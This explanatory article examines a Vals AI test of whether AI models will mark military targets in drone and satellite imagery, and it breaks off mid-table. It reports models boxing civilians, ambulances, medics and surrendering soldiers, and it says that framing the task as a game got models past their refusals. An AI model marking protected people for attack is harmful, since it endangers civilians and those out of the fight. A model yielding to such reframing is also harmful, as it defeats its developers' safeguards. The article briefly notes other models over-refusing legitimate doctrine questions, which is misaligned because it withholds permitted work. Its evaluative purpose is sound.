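# Vals AI's November 2026 test of whether AI models will pick military targets

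## What did Vals AI test, and why?

On 17 November 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests other firms' AI models, published *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, a report on whether those models will help pick targets for weapons. In it, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov describe giving drone and satellite images to general-purpose models, which people otherwise use for office work and programming, and asking for people, vehicles and buildings to attack. The models usually complied, and they often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, all of which the law of armed conflict protects.

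Jaff and Ozerov generated most of the drone images by building a fictional battlefield in 3D software and saving pictures from it; the satellite images were real. Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, wrongly wrote that the researchers supplied drone footage of real-world scenes. The models marked things in pictures, reported whether people were visible, and, in one version of one test, chose where a simulated drone should fly next. The article's headline is wrong to call this "drone striking", because no model launched anything and nobody asked one to decide on a launch.

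Rayan Krishnan and Langston Nashold founded Vals AI. Both studied computer science at Stanford, according to their investor a16z. The company mainly produces benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and most of them test models on the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) announced a $40 million investment in August 2026 and wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited the company's results in the documents they issue with new models. He argues that too many benchmarks come from the companies that build the models, and he promotes Vals AI as independent. That independence counts in the report's favour, but Vals AI sells outside testing, so it also gains when outside testing finds a gap.

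Weapons were a fairly new subject for Vals AI. In early October, its home page, *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, listed cybersecurity, self-improving AI systems, and mental health as examples of the risks the company measured.

The test covered 14 models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026). Three came from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.5) and three from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna). The test also included Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. At least four of the remaining six models came from the other four developers. Jaff and Ozerov state their main conclusion about "all frontier models", which a sample of 14 cannot strictly support, even if it includes several of the strongest models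 on sale.

### The kill chain

Armed forces use the phrase "kill chain" for the steps that lead from noticing a possible target to striking it and checking the result. The usual American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the wording to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on Earth. "Engage" and "assess" came later. *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, from the military reference publisher The Lightning Press, presents the same six as the steps of dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during an operation.

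Suppose an army unit flies a small drone along a forest road to look for supply trucks. Someone watching the video notices a dark rectangle under the trees (find). A closer pass confirms that it is an enemy army truck and gives its coordinates (fix). The drone stays overhead as the truck drives on (track). Staff choose a weapon, check who and what else is near the road, and ask a commander to approve or reject the strike (target). If the commander approves, a gun crew fires (engage), and the drone checks the damage (assess).

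In the step misleadingly called "target", the attacker matches the truck with a weapon and gets approval. Vals AI gave the models the job of target identification, which means marking the truck as something to attack. Most of that work happens earlier, under "find" and "fix". In a comment on NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy places positive identification in the "fix" step of dynamic targeting. Positive identification means confirming that an object is what the attacker thinks it is, so this early part of the chain is already important.

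*Measuring the Machines that Kill*, a commentary on military AI by benvanroo, gives a plainer version of the sequence. The steps, taken from a series of US exercises called Scarlet Dragon, are to identify things of interest, locate them, narrow them down to lawful targets, rank them, assign them to firing units, and fire. Formal US doctrine also puts developing and ranking targets before the commander's decision. Vals AI's drone test covers identifying and locating, and its satellite test adds ranking. It is harder to say whether the tests cover narrowing to lawful targets. A model asked for military targets has to do some of this narrowing even if the request doesn't spell it out, and many of the most troubling marks in the report are failures to do it.

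Jaff and Ozerov asked the models for the information that a person or a weapons system would use in the strike decision, which is the choice to attack a target that has already been marked. They did not ask the models to make that decision because, they write, models typically refuse to. The results therefore don't show how often any model would agree to fire. If an officer reviews every mark, the model's answer is advice, but if software attacks whatever the model marks, the mark determines the strike, and the model's refusal to order strikes would not prevent it.

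Dorsey (2026) offers an independent argument for looking at this earlier step in *Testing the Limits*, an essay written with a former leader of OpenAI's geopolitics team. Dorsey objects to the "red lines" that AI companies draw around military use. Those lines concern extreme cases, such as fully autonomous weapons with no human involvement, and Dorsey argues that they distract from systems companies are helping to build today, which select, identify, prioritize and validate targets for human decision-makers. Vals AI put "autonomous weapons" in its title, but the work it gave the models would fit just as well into the kind of system that worries Dorsey.

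### Three tests

The first test used a made-up battlefield set in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, civilians, journalists and medics. Jaff and Ozerov placed almost 200 camera views in the scene. The models marked targets in images from drones that only observe, bomber drones, and kamikaze drones, which destroy themselves on impact.

In the second, a long simulated survey, a model received observer-drone images one after another and reported whether people were visible. When it reported people, a simulated strike followed, and the model then saw a generated picture of the casualties. Vals AI wanted to see whether the model would continue.

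In the third test, models marked and ranked targets in satellite images of Minab, Iran, where a US strike hit a school beside a military complex in February 2026. The images predate the strike.

| Test | Images | Task | What Vals AI counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone target identification | Mostly generated, from a 3D battlefield | Mark targets | Trials with at least one target marked; marks on protected people and objects |
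| Battlefield survey | Simulated observer-drone views, with generated pictures of casualties | Report whether people are visible; in one condition, also direct the drone | Whether a model stopped, and how far it had gone |
| Satellite imagery | Real images of Minab from 2024 and 2025 | Mark and rank targets | Trials in which the model marked the school |

Each test also had a game condition, which presented the same task as part of a game. Comparing the two versions gives some idea of how firmly a model refuses.

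### What counts as a safeguard, and what counts as a result

A refusal happens when the model itself declines a user's request. A blocking classifier is a separate filter, run by the company that provides the model, that checks requests or answers and stops those it recognises as dangerous. The two can look alike to users, who get no answer either way. But a refusal depends on how the model interprets the situation, so a user may be able to get past it by describing the situation differently. A separate filter need not depend on the model's interpretation, but people who run an openly published model on their own machines can leave the filter out.

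The only resistance Vals AI met was refusals by the models, which it describes as uncommon. No classifier blocked its requests. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half of the models identified targets immediately when prompted. According to a sentence Wilkins quotes from the report, every model "gave targets at least some of the time". These descriptions can all be true, because a model that usually declines but marks a target in one trial out of twenty still gave targets some of the time.

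A trial without a mark is not necessarily a refusal, either. The model may correctly report that an empty field contains nothing to attack, or it may miss a soldier in a trench. A count of trials with at least one mark does not distinguish these cases from those in which the model declined on principle.

Vals AI set out to measure willingness, meaning whether a model would do the task at all. This differs from accuracy, which is whether the model marks the right object and recognises what it is, and from lawfulness, which is whether attacking that object would be legal. A model that marks a tank correctly is willing and accurate, and the tank may well be a lawful target. A model that marks an ambulance may have located the vehicle perfectly but still picked something that nobody may attack. A mark on bare ground shows little beyond willingness. Jaff and Ozerov write that they did not specifically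 evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict.

That disclaimer slightly overstates the separation, because the report uses legal categories when it counts marks on civilians and ambulances. The count alone also doesn't show why a model made those marks. The model may have mistaken a medic for a fighter, or recognised the medic and marked him anyway. Better vision might fix the first error, which is one of perception, but not the second, which is one of judgement.

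Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), which Vals AI cites, measures models' ability. Anthropic asked models to work out where 6,000 social media photographs had been taken, and its Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 km. The closest human comparison is a median error of 151 km, by top players of a game built on street-level images, on a similar but not identical task. Models also wrote software to fly a simulated attack drone into a vehicle. Claude Opus 5's code hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches and a moving vehicle in dull colours on 8%. Its hit rate across all nine settings was 20%.

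Vals AI measured whether a model would agree to help a stranger who asked, which those figures don't cover, but it didn't measure how good the help would be. Anthropic says its tests of finding and locating people mostly resemble surveillance in large cities, and it leaves pinpointing someone on a thinly populated battlefield to future research. Vals AI's drone scenes are close to that battlefield situation, so neither report shows how accurately these models identify targets there.

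Vals AI's test contrasts more sharply with *ARMOR 2025* (2026) on lawfulness. *ARMOR 2025*, a benchmark of military rules and doctrine, counts any refusal of a doctrinally valid question as a failure. Older models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused questions about when forces may fire, apparently because phrases like "hostile intent" triggered their safety training. The same cautious model could therefore do well on Vals AI's test and badly on *ARMOR 2025*. *ARMOR 2025* is designed for a military that wants correct answers about its own rules, while Vals AI is most concerned about non-state actors, from whom a developer would presumably want to withhold targeting help altogether.

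### Why conventional weapons

Jaff and Ozerov say that research on misuse has concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cyberattacks, and that frontier models have guardrails in those areas. They say conventional weapons have had comparatively little attention. Developers' own policies fit this description. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with published safety policies. It lists help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that copies itself and automated AI research as examples of the dangerous abilities for which such policies set thresholds.

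"Comparatively little" is a fair description, but there was some earlier work. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposed a benchmark for the legal and moral risks of language models that advise military commanders, and found that models differed enough that choosing one means deciding how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic's ability tests appeared two months before Vals AI's report. Vals AI adds a test of willingness at one narrow point in the chain, using pictures as input and comparing models from several developers.

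People were already using AI models to develop weapons before Vals AI ran its test. Anthropic (2026), in a threat report covering December 2025 to August 2026, listed conventional weapons development among seven kinds of harmful activity it had disrupted on its service. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Internazionale, quotes the company on users who built software for missiles, armed drones and bombs, and for "the targeting and control systems that operate them". After finding such cases, Anthropic introduced classifiers to block requests related to weapons development. No such classifier blocked Vals AI's later requests, which asked models to read images.

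Jaff and Ozerov also argue that a model that readily performs tasks lethal to humans may add to the danger of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers never intended, in this case with access to autonomous weapons. They say safety research has neglected this, and they consider it more urgent because models are improving quickly at interpreting images and controlling robots. This argument is more speculative than the one about misuse, because the tests show models carrying out a task that a user set, and willingness to follow such instructions is at most one part of that danger.

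## Which people and buildings may not be attacked, and how can a test count mistakes?

The main treaties of the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually known as Additional Protocol I. The Conventions mostly protect people who are out of the fighting or in enemy hands, such as wounded soldiers, shipwrecked sailors, prisoners of war and civilians under occupation. The Protocol adds detailed rules on what an army may attack, so it contains most of the law on picking targets.

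### The rule of distinction

Article 48 of the Protocol sets out the basic rule, which lawyers call distinction. The parties to a conflict must always distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and they may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 50 defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few related groups, such as inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Article 51 forbids directing attacks at civilians.

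Article 52 sets a two-part test for whether an object may be attacked. The object must make an "effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the test because of what it is. A farmhouse might meet the test while a mortar crew is firing from it, but would normally become a civilian object again once the crew had left for good.

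The law requires more than marking the right targets. Article 51 also bans attacks expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected. Even if a model marks a tank correctly, attacking it could be unlawful because of the civilians sheltering beside it.

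### Which states the treaties bind

Surf Wiki's *List of parties to the Geneva Conventions* counts 196 states as parties to the 1949 Conventions, including every member of the United Nations. The Protocol has 175 parties, and it matters here which states have not joined.

Vals AI modelled its drone scenes on the war in Ukraine, where the Protocol binds both sides. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* lists Ukraine as a party, and the treaty collection of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, records that Russia ratified it in September 1989. The satellite test concerns a war whose main parties never joined the Protocol. The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists the United States and Iran as states that signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. The Reagan administration decided against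 ratification in 1986. A report on that decision by the ILA American Branch (2016), a body of international lawyers, describes a particular worry in Washington that the Protocol might give some non-state groups the same combatant privileges as a state's soldiers.

States outside the Protocol still have to follow customary law, the rules that states generally observe because they accept them as legally binding. An article on Just Security, a site about law and national security, says the Protocol's definition of a military objective is widely recognised as custom. Another on Lawfare, a similar site, says the same of the duty to verify targets, and adds that the United States accepts the general rule on precautions as custom. Every Casualty Counts' *Victim status* cites the standard study of customary law for separate rules on medical personnel, journalists and people who are out of the fight.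 All the categories in Vals AI's images are therefore protected in both wars, though American lawyers have disagreed with the Protocol about cases of doubt.

The Protocol mainly covers wars between states. When an armed group fights its own government, a different and smaller set of treaty rules applies. The principle of distinction still holds in these wars, but the definition of a civilian is adjusted. *Civilian person*, an entry in the legal casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines civilians in such wars as people who belong neither to the state's forces nor to an organised armed group.

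### Applying the rules to the images

Journalists on dangerous assignments in a war zone count as civilians under Article 79, so the press figures in the drone scenes have the same protection as the villagers. Civilians keep that protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Soldiers may shoot back at a villager who is firing at them, but they may not shoot a villager for supporting the other side or a reporter for filming the battle.

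Medics are a less obvious case because many of them are soldiers. Article 43 leaves medical personnel out of its definition of combatants, and the First Geneva Convention protects military medics. Article 15 of Additional Protocol I protects civilian medics, and Article 21 gives ambulances the same protection as field hospitals and other mobile medical units. A person or vehicle qualifies by being assigned exclusively to medical work. The red cross or red crescent helps an attacker recognise that assignment, but it isn't part of the definition.

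Under Article 13, a civilian medical unit loses its protection only if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian function, and normally only after the unit has ignored a warning from the attacker. The unit can have armed sentries, and its staff can carry light weapons to defend themselves and their patients, without losing that protection. A rifle beside an ambulance is therefore a poor reason to mark the ambulance as a target, though it might lead a model to do so.

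Soldiers who can no longer fight, or have stopped, are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Under Article 41, a soldier qualifies if he is in the enemy's power, "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or is unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that he cannot defend himself. In each case he must also refrain from hostile acts and not try to escape. A soldier who is merely running away or asleep in a trench is still a lawful target.

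A single aerial picture is weakest as evidence of whether a person is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). A man lying still in a field may be wounded, asleep or hiding, and only being wounded would protect him. Raised hands are easier to interpret, but a still image does not show what the man does next. The Protocol partly allows for this difficulty, because it forbids attacks on a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as *hors de combat*. An attacker who could have looked again but didn't cannot use an unclear first look as an excuse.

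A school is a civilian object unless its use, or another feature in Article 52, makes it a military objective. Soldiers firing from the classrooms could make it one, but a barracks next door would not. Any attack on that barracks would have to follow the rules on proportionality and precautions. Just Security argues that there is no room for doubt about the school in Minab, because it was a working elementary school in session.

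### Cases of doubt

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a matching rule for objects normally in civilian use, such as schools, houses and places of worship. If the attacker is unsure whether such an object is being used for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Several states attached declarations, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, on how others should judge their commanders. Canada's declaration says that commanders must decide on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and that nobody may judge those decisions by what came to light later. Australia and Austria made similar statements. An honest and reasonable mistake can therefore be lawful even when the person killed was a civilian.

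When the US Department of Defense first published its *Law of War Manual* in 2015, it denied that customary law contained any legal presumption of civilian status. The 2023 revision, quoted in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

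A companion piece, the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision – What's In a Presumption?*, argues that this is incomplete. It compares the presumption with the one in a criminal trial, where telling jurors that the defendant is presumed innocent means almost nothing until someone explains what it takes to overcome that presumption. The manual requires the commander to act in good faith, which describes an attitude but not how much information the commander needs. The U.S. Department of Defense also stressed, when it announced the update, that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

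The rule on doubt is still useful for a model that marks targets. If the picture does not show whether a figure is a soldier or a farmer, the model should leave the figure unmarked, or at least report that the figure's status is unclear.

### A mark is not an attack

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Drawing a box on a picture is not an act of violence, and no law of war forbids a computer program from drawing one around an ambulance. The duties in Article 57 fall on the people who plan or decide on an attack. An officer who checks a wrongly placed box and rejects it has done what the law requires.

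If the officer attacks anyway, the legal result depends on what the attackers intended, what they knew and what they did to verify the target. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, explains that a strike on civilians or civilian objects is the war crime of attacking them only if someone intentionally directed it at them with the required knowledge. If the strike was a mistake, the question is whether the attackers took constant care and did everything practically possible to verify the target. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* likewise separates wilful attacks from failures of verification, but notes that an indiscriminate attack can also be a war crime.

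Vals AI's tests contained no attacker with intentions or a duty to verify, no real weapon, and no expected military advantage. Jaff and Ozerov could count marks on things that the law protects, but they had no attack to judge as lawful or unlawful. That is a good reason for their disclaimer about legal compliance.

The marks can still matter legally to whoever builds a weapon around the model. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks at the UN, argues that the duties of verification and care all assume an attacker who can foresee how a system will behave. Article 36 of the Protocol also requires its parties to review new weapons before using them. A commander who knows that a model often marks ambulances, but lets software strike whatever it marks, would find it hard to argue that a medic's death in such a strike was an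 unforeseeable mistake.

### Two rates and a worked example

Two measures are useful for reading the drone results. The any-target rate is the share of trials, or runs of the task, in which a model marked at least one target, lawful or not. Wilkins quotes Vals AI's wording for this count, "selected at least one target". The protected-mark rate is the share of trials in which a model marked at least one protected person or object.

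Both rates score each trial as yes or no, so marking only an ambulance counts the same as marking an ambulance, two medics and a family. The rates are also coarse when there are few trials. EconoTimes reports 32 trials per condition for the satellite test, so one trial changes a rate there by about three percentage points.

A third measure, precision, is the number of marks on lawful targets divided by the total number of marks.

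This example uses an invented scene, not one of Vals AI's. It contains six lawful targets (a tank, an army truck, an artillery piece and three soldiers in a trench) and four protected people and objects (a farmer, a journalist, an ambulance and a soldier with his hands up). Five imaginary models are each given the scene 20 times.

| Invented model | Marks on lawful targets | Marks on protected ones | Any-target rate | Protected-mark rate | Precision |
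|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything | 120 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Marks only the three soldiers in the trench | 60 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always refuses | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Refuses 15 times, marks everything 5 times | 30 | 20 | 25% | 25% | 60% |
| Marks all six lawful targets every time, and the ambulance 5 times | 120 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 96% |

If we count only marks on protected people and buildings, the model that always refuses ties with the one that marks only the soldiers in the trench. The second model told lawful targets from protected ones in every trial, although it missed half of the lawful targets. We can't tell whether the refusing model can do this, because it marked nothing, which also makes its precision zero divided by zero, or undefined.

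The last two rows are more like what a real test might produce. Both models have a protected-mark rate of 25%, for different reasons. One usually refuses, but doesn't distinguish protected targets from lawful ones when it complies. The other never refuses and is right about the ambulance three times out of four.

Dividing the protected-mark rate by the any-target rate separates them. The result is the share of complying trials that included a protected mark, since every trial with a protected mark is also a trial with a mark. That share is 100% for the model that usually refuses and 25% for the other. This also works on published figures, provided both rates come from the same trials. It matters most when a game condition makes a cautious model comply more often, because the model's protected-mark rate will then probably rise even if its judgement about who is a civilian hasn't changed.

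A developer who wants to keep strangers from getting any targeting help should look at the any-target rate. On that measure, the model that marks only soldiers does as badly as the one that marks everything. An army that has already decided to use a model would care more about precision and how many lawful targets the model misses.

Precision also depends on the scene. Marking everything gives 60% precision here because six of the ten things are lawful targets. In a village with one soldier and nine civilians, it would give 10%. The protected-mark rate also varies with the scene, since a model cannot mark a protected person in a picture that contains none. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only when all of them are tested on the same mix of images.

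Such a score also differs from a legal judgement, which depends on what an attacker knew or should have known. The score relies on what the scene's builder knows, such as that a certain figure is a farmer. If the farmer is a dozen grey pixels, a careful human analyst might mark him too. The score would count that as an error, and it probably is one under the rule on doubt. Giving the same pictures to trained analysts would help separate errors of perception from errors of judgement.

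### What a model test can say about the law

In *Testing the Limits*, Dorsey and Sarah Shoker doubt that tests of this general type can show much about lawful use. The law requires distinction, precautions and proportionality from an attacker, and people meet or fail to meet those requirements inside an organisation. An evaluation should therefore cover the whole arrangement of model, data, screens, operators, command structure and working speed. A model that does acceptably on fixed questions may do much worse when tired people receive thousands of its answers and have seconds for each.

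They write that some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000, and that the United States credits AI systems with generating roughly 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At the American rate, the 96% precision of the best mixed result in the invented table would leave about 40 wrongly marked targets a day for someone to catch. Whether anyone would catch them depends on staffing, training, time and the willingness to contradict a machine. A test of the model alone measures none of these. Shoker and Dorsey mention over-reliance and the gradual loss of human skill as well-documented risks that company tests leave out.

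They conclude that states should demonstrate before deployment that a system can operate within the law, and that companies should give states the information to do so. The public should not have to wait for evidence of harm. They also argue that better technology can raise the legal standard, because attackers are expected to take precautions that a new tool makes feasible. They are unimpressed by a Defense Department report that an AI assistant cut the time for validating information about civilians by 97% in an exercise, because a faster check is not necessarily better.

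Human Rights Watch takes a similar view but also asks for an immediate moratorium on AI as a basis for targeting decisions. It argues that simulations only partly show how a system fails, and that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another. It also rejects time pressure as an excuse when the attacker created the pressure by choosing a faster system. That position is hard to reconcile with the American emphasis on the "speed of relevance", and the disagreement is partly about what "feasible" means. Canada's declaration defines it as what is practically possible in all the circumstances, but leaves open whether those circumstances include the pace an army chooses for itself.

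The argument is persuasive against anyone who offers a good benchmark score as proof that a model is safe to use in targeting, but it gives less reason to dismiss a bad score. If a model marks surrendering soldiers as targets in calm conditions with a clear picture, the people around it have to correct the mistake, and Shoker and Dorsey's account of the pace gives little reason to assume that they will. The essay calls for testing in context, independent oversight and transparency, but it does not set an acceptable error rate or say how a system should compare with human analysts working without one.

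Shoker and Dorsey are writing about states, which have commanders, legal advisers and at least a duty to review their weapons. A small armed group that connects a commercial model to a cheap drone may have none of these. The model's own refusals and mistakes would then affect the outcome much more, and a test of the model alone would come closer to testing the whole system.

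## How were the drone scenes built, and what did models mark in them?

To count marks on protected people, a tester must know who is in each picture, and real drone video often doesn't make that clear. So Jaff and Ozerov built a virtual battlefield and decided in advance who each person was. They made the scene and everyone in it, from soldiers to medics and press, with Three.js, a free programming library for drawing 3D graphics in a web browser. They then saved still frames from the scene's almost 200 camera views.

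The frames imitate footage from kamikaze, bomber and observer drones, and in real use people look quite different from each type. An observer drone usually watches from a distance, so a person may be only a few dozen pixels tall. A bomber drone has to fly above its target, so its camera mostly shows helmets, hats and vehicle roofs. A kamikaze drone flies at its target, so a person in its path grows to fill much of the frame. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов. Достаточно назвать войну игрой*, an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, calls the kamikaze type FPV (first-person view) drones, a name that comes from the pilot steering by live video from the drone's own camera. Ukrainian forces have widely adopted small and medium drones of this kind, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*,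 a study from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### From 3D scene to drone picture

Antipov writes that the researchers ran frames from their 3D scenes through an image model, which added terrain detail, video noise and interface elements to make them resemble a real drone recording. Unprocessed frames from a simple 3D scene tend to look like an old video game. Video noise is the streaks and speckles that a weak radio link leaves on a picture. Interface elements are the readouts and symbols over a pilot's view, which on a real drone might include a battery level or a crosshair.

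That overlay matters for what the test measures. A plain aerial photograph of a village could come from a farmer or a mapping company, and a model might reasonably give the user the benefit of the doubt. A pilot's readouts over a picture of trenches, together with a request for military targets, leave much less room for an innocent explanation. (Whether the models believed the pictures is a separate question, which bears on how far the results apply to real weapons.)

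### What a built scene gains and loses

Jaff and Ozerov placed every object themselves, so they know that a figure beside the road is a medic even where the picture is unclear. Someone who labels real combat video has to work from the same pixels as the model. They may never learn the truth about a man lying in a field, and then nobody can say whether marking him was a mistake.

A builder can also include as many rare cases as the test needs. Surrenders, ambulances and journalists probably make up a small part of the footage from any war, although they matter most for distinction. Software also lets the builder change one thing at a time. The same man can stand in the same field and light, once with a rifle and once with his hands up. If a model marks him in both pictures, the raised hands did not affect its choice. AI models train on huge collections of internet material, which may well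 include combat videos from Ukraine, but they can't have trained on these frames, which had not yet been published.

Built scenes are less realistic than real footage. All the views show one invented place, so the same ambulance may appear in many frames, and a model that mistakes it for an army truck may repeat the mistake in each. Almost 200 views therefore contain less variety than 200 pictures from different battles would. Real soldiers also hide, wear mixed or torn clothing, and disappear behind smoke and branches, but a built scene includes such complications only if the tester thinks to add them.

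It is hard to tell which way the built scene biases the results. If its figures are easier to recognise than real ones, models would make more mistakes on a real battlefield. If they are crude, with an armband reduced to a smudge, the poor images may cause some of the mistakes, and models might do better with good real video.

The image model can also make the tester's answer key wrong. The key describes the objects in the 3D scene, but the AI models being tested were given a picture that the image model had redrawn, and redrawing loses small details most easily. If it drops a raised arm that was three pixels wide, or turns a farmer's cap into something like a helmet, the key still lists a surrendering soldier or a civilian, while the picture now shows a fighter. A model that marked the figure would then be penalized for a choice that was correct for the picture it was given. To rule this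 out, someone has to compare the processed frames with the originals, at least for the frames that show protected people. Large objects such as ambulances are less likely to be altered this way than gestures and badges.

### The marking task

Each model received a picture and an instruction to mark every visible military target. According to Wilkins, the instructions used the terms "military targets" and "military objectives", and the models had to mark these with boxes. A box is a rectangle around part of the picture, and image software usually reports an object's location this way.

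People already use AI for work like this in Ukraine, where CSIS says it significantly improves jobs such as drone footage analysis and target recognition. CSIS adds that such systems typically don't carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and engaging targets on their own.

The models' task was to box military objectives, not civilians or medics. The treaty's term "military objective" excludes an ambulance doing its normal work, so a model that boxed one made an error, whether or not it should have accepted the task.

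Some of these failures may have a fairly innocent explanation. Software that draws boxes is commonly used to find every person and vehicle in a picture. A general-purpose model that has seen many examples of this may do the same, boxing everything that stands out and giving little weight to the word "military". The model's labels for its boxes would help test this. The label "ambulance" suggests that the model identified the vehicle correctly and included it anyway, while "army truck" suggests a mistake of perception, though both errors are equally bad if a weapon strikes whatever is inside the box.

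### How many trials, and what counts as a hit?

Antipov and Wilkins both report rates for the drone test but not the number of trials. EconoTimes gives a figure of 32 trials per condition, but that is for the satellite test. The drone test must have used a different number if its rates are simple shares of trials. Two models have a rate of 71%, which is impossible with 32 trials because 22 out of 32 is 69% and 23 out of 32 is 72%.

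The published rates of 71%, 36% and 6% give a rough lower limit on the number of trials per model. If every model faced the same number and the rates are ordinary shares rounded to whole numbers, the minimum is 66 trials, with 47, 24 and 4 of them marked. Many larger numbers also fit, including one trial for each of about 200 camera views. The margin of error around the 71% would be about 11 percentage points either way with 66 trials and about 6 with 200. The true margin is probably wider, because frames from a single scene resemble each other. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain differences this large between the three rates.

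For the any-target rate, Antipov confirms, a box on any military object counted, so it doesn't matter how well the box fits.

How closely a box fits its target matters a great deal when testers want to determine *what* a model marked. The standard measure in computer vision is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Testers often require a score of at least 0.5. In an invented example, a person is 10 pixels wide and 20 tall, and the model draws a box of the right size but 5 pixels too far to one side. The shared area is 100 pixels and the total is 300, so the score is 0.33 and the box counts as a miss, although anyone looking at the picture would see that it was on the person. The same 5-pixel error on a tank 100 pixels wide gives a score of about 0.9. Testers using a strict rule of this kind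 would therefore miss many marks on distant people but count nearly all marks on vehicles.

A looser rule, which counts a protected person as marked whenever he is inside a box, has the opposite fault. A model that draws one big box around a trench also "marks" the medic kneeling in it. Similarly, a sloppy box around a fighter standing beside an ambulance may include half of the vehicle. Neither Antipov nor Wilkins explains how Vals AI dealt with such cases. Its method affects any rate for a particular kind of protected person, but not the any-target rates.

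### How often the models marked something

The press accounts give baseline rates (those without any mention of a game) for four of the 14 models. Wilkins reports all four, and Antipov gives the same rate for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Developer | Trials with at least one mark | Trials without a mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 71% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 71% | 29% |
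| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 36% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6% | 94% |

The models differed widely in how often they marked something. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are both among the strongest models on sale, yet Fable did so about twelve times as often as Astra. Strong models evidently don't always comply with this request, and something in how each company trains its models must explain the difference. The three Anthropic models also differ from one another, which suggests that a company's written policy on weapons doesn't determine how each of its models behaves.

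A trial without a mark isn't necessarily a refusal, but empty pictures can explain only a small part of the results in the table. GPT-6 Astra marked something in 92% of trials when the researchers described the task as a game, so if the pictures were the same, at most about 8% had nothing for it to mark. Astra's 6% rate without that description is therefore unlikely to reflect an inability to spot targets and must come mainly from declining the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 also marked nothing in about a fifth of the trials in which Astra marked something under the game description. Those could be refusals or oversights, or Astra may have marked things that weren't really targets.

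These figures are somewhat at odds with Vals AI's summary that models seldom refused. Two of the four models left most of their trials unmarked, and the unweighted average of the four rates is 46%. The summary covers 14 models and three different tests, so it could still be right if the other ten models complied more readily or refusals were rarer in the other two tests. But someone who read only the summary wouldn't guess that one of the leading models nearly always declined when asked plainly. Terrill's statement that about half of the models identified targets immediately fits the table better, though he doesn't link it to the drone test.

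All four published rates are for models from two American companies. The press accounts give no baseline drone rates for the Chinese models. Those models matter to the argument about armed groups because anyone can download an openly published model and run it without supervision.

### Civilians, medics and surrendering soldiers

Vals AI writes that in drone images the models "often targeted civilians, ambulances, and surrendering or incapacitated soldiers". The accounts list somewhat different protected people and objects. Antipov includes medical staff and soldiers with raised hands. Only NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ выбирал мирных жителей, скорые и школу в Иране* (2026), a Russian-language article on an Israeli news site, mentions journalists.

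| Marked as a target | Vals AI's key points | Antipov | NEWSru.co.il |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ambulances | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Medics | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
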